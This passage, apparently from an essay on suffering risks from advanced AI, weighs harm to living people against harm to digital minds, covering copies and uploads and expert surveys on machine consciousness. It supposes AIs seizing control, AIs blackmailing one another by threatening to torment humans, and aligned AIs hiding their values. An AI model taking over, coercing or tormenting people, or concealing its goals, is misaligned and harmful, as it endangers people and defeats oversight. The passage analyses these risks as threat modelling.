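One argument for expecting torment is that if an AI cares about living people, other AIs have a reason to threaten those people. A participant in the debate thought such threats would become likely in a world with 10 to 100 powerful AIs. Another replied that they would happen only if developers had solved alignment, a second AI appeared before the first had taken complete control, and the second AI preferred blackmail to all its other options.

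Having more AIs would make it more likely that at least one was aligned. If each had an independent 5% chance of being aligned (a made-up figure), the chance that at least one was aligned would be about 40% with ten AIs and more than 99% with a hundred. But AIs trained by similar methods would tend to all be aligned or all be misaligned, so adding more would raise the chance by less than this calculation suggests. Even with one aligned AI and many misaligned ones, someone would still have to make a threat, and it would have to fail and be carried out, for the threat to cause this suffering.

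AIs might also hide what they care about, so that neither humans nor other AIs could tell which ones were aligned. This would protect people to some extent, because a threat to hurt them is useless against an AI that seems not to care. But an aligned AI would reveal that it values people if it openly defended them. To stay hidden, it would have to protect them by doing things that an indifferent AI might also have reason to do, such as maintaining power stations that people and AIs both use.

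### Copies of people

Copying makes it harder to say whether a victim is alive now. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact or nearly exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the original. If an AI scanned all 8 billion living people, destroying their brains in the process, and then tormented a thousand copies of each, the victims could be counted either as people alive now or as new minds.

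| View of the copies | Number of victims | Victims who are people alive now |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy is the original person | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| One copy of each person continues that person's life, and the rest are new people | 8 trillion | 8 billion |
| Every copy is a new person | 8 trillion | None |

All three views have problems. Once two copies have different experiences, they seem to be two people, so it is odd to call both the same person as the original. If only one of them continues the original's life, there must be some reason why it is that one, and there is none if the copies are exact. If every copy is a new person, scanning kills the original, even when the copy wakes up remembering everything and believing it survived.

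The total suffering is the same in every row, so someone who cares equally about all minds doesn't need to settle the question. But a living person would need to settle it to know whether to fear the outcome for herself. On the last view, she would fear the scan as she would any other death, but what happened to the copies would happen to somebody else. She might still care about it, as she would about what happened to her children.

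Redwood Research's definition of death also affects the count, because it includes uploading people without their consent if they wouldn't accept it on reflection, even if they would object only because of what happened to them as uploads. By that definition, everyone in the example has died, but on the first two views in the table, they have all survived and are suffering. Some of the deaths in Redwood Research's estimate could therefore be cases that other people would classify as living people being tormented.

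Digital minds are hard to count even when they aren't copies of human brains. In Shiller's example, one model running on one group of chips generates the conversation of a hundred virtual friends. He counts these as a hundred minds because their users would see them that way. He also considers measuring computation instead, which avoids deciding where one mind stops and another starts. Measuring total experience would also avoid counting copies, but it wouldn't show whether those experiences belonged to people alive today.

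### What counts, and who can feel

The astronomical definition of suffering risk excludes many cases in which living people are victims. Tormenting 8 billion people for one lifetime probably doesn't meet it. In the earlier example, the definition excludes the 70% of scenarios in which only living people suffer, leaving none in which living people are victims. It might even exclude the other 30% if each digital mind suffered for only an hour.

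Living people could suffer on an astronomical scale only if their lives became extraordinarily long. To make today's 8 billion people suffer as much as the cruel regime discussed earlier would inflict in a billion years, an AI would have to keep each of them alive for about that long. It could inflict the same suffering much sooner by uploading their minds to computers. At a million times the speed of a human brain, a billion years of experience would take a thousand calendar years. So the worst outcomes for living people mostly depend on whether an upload would be the same person as the original and whether it could feel.

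If digital minds can't suffer, living people and animals are the only possible victims. In the example, the expected number of digital victims is proportional to the chance that digital minds can suffer. With a 10% chance, living people make up only about 0.02% of the expected victims. They become the majority only if the chance is below about one in 54,000. So when the possible numbers are this large, most of the expected victims are digital even if digital suffering is unlikely.

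Experts disagree widely on this point. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters. Their median estimate was a 90% chance that computers could in principle have subjective experience, and they gave a 73% chance that someone would eventually create such a system. If the first one appeared by 2040, the median respondent expected digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already considered digital minds likely or important.

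An expert quoted anonymously in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was far more sceptical, and thought that current methods of building AI were extremely unlikely to produce anything conscious. The expert mentioned a chance of one in a million, but added that if they did, developers might instantly cause many orders of magnitude more suffering than all factory farming ever has. If the chance of any digital mind being able to suffer were one in a million, living people would make up about 95% of the expected victims in the example. Living people would be a minority again if the possible number of digital minds were 10^18 rather than 10^15.

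Digital minds that can suffer might still have good lives. Caviola and Saad's respondents disagreed about whether digital minds would fare well or badly overall, and leaned slightly towards well. Optimists said that developers could design digital minds to be happy and that the minds might be able to modify themselves. Pessimists mentioned neglect, mistreatment and pain during training. Respondents also thought brain simulations were the type of digital mind most likely to be capable of experience in principle, though they expected machine-learning systems to come first. If they are right, copies of humans are more likely to be able to suffer than most other digital minds, but may not exist until much later.

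### Why the answer matters to people who discount the future

Someone who cares only about people alive now can ignore the 0.002% in the example and look instead at how likely a catastrophe is and how often its victims would include the living. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI kills everyone and a 0.1% chance that it causes immense suffering instead, with everyone alive among the victims in 70% of those cases. Each living person then has a 10% chance of being killed and a 0.07% chance of being tormented. On these invented figures, torment would have to be more than about 140 times as bad as death to be the greater worry, which isn't absurd for some of the fates described above.

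This is why some people think the danger to living people deserves more attention. It could alarm those who have no interest in the far future, even if the suffering weren't astronomical. One reply in the online debate was that cruel rulers with obedient AIs are a more serious and more familiar danger to living people. Many monarchs have tortured people they disliked. A mildly sadistic ruler with advanced AI might torment only a few enemies and give everyone else a good life, but nobody could count on that.

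The answer also affects which precautions seem useful. Someone concerned only with the living should care most about threats, revenge and the years around a takeover, when there are still people to coerce or punish. She would see no benefit in making worker programs painless unless she expected to become one. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry, and so thinks it bad to create miserable lives, would care about both kinds of harm. Shulman and Bostrom say that views of this kind imply that the existing population should make large sacrifices, if necessary, to avoid creating digital minds with enormously negative welfare.

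These priorities could conflict if developers built them into an AI. An AI that cared only about people alive today would have no reason to give in to a threat against newly made minds. A selfish threatener would therefore gain nothing by creating such minds to suffer, and would have to threaten living people instead. But the same AI would have no objection to using suffering minds for its own research and labour.
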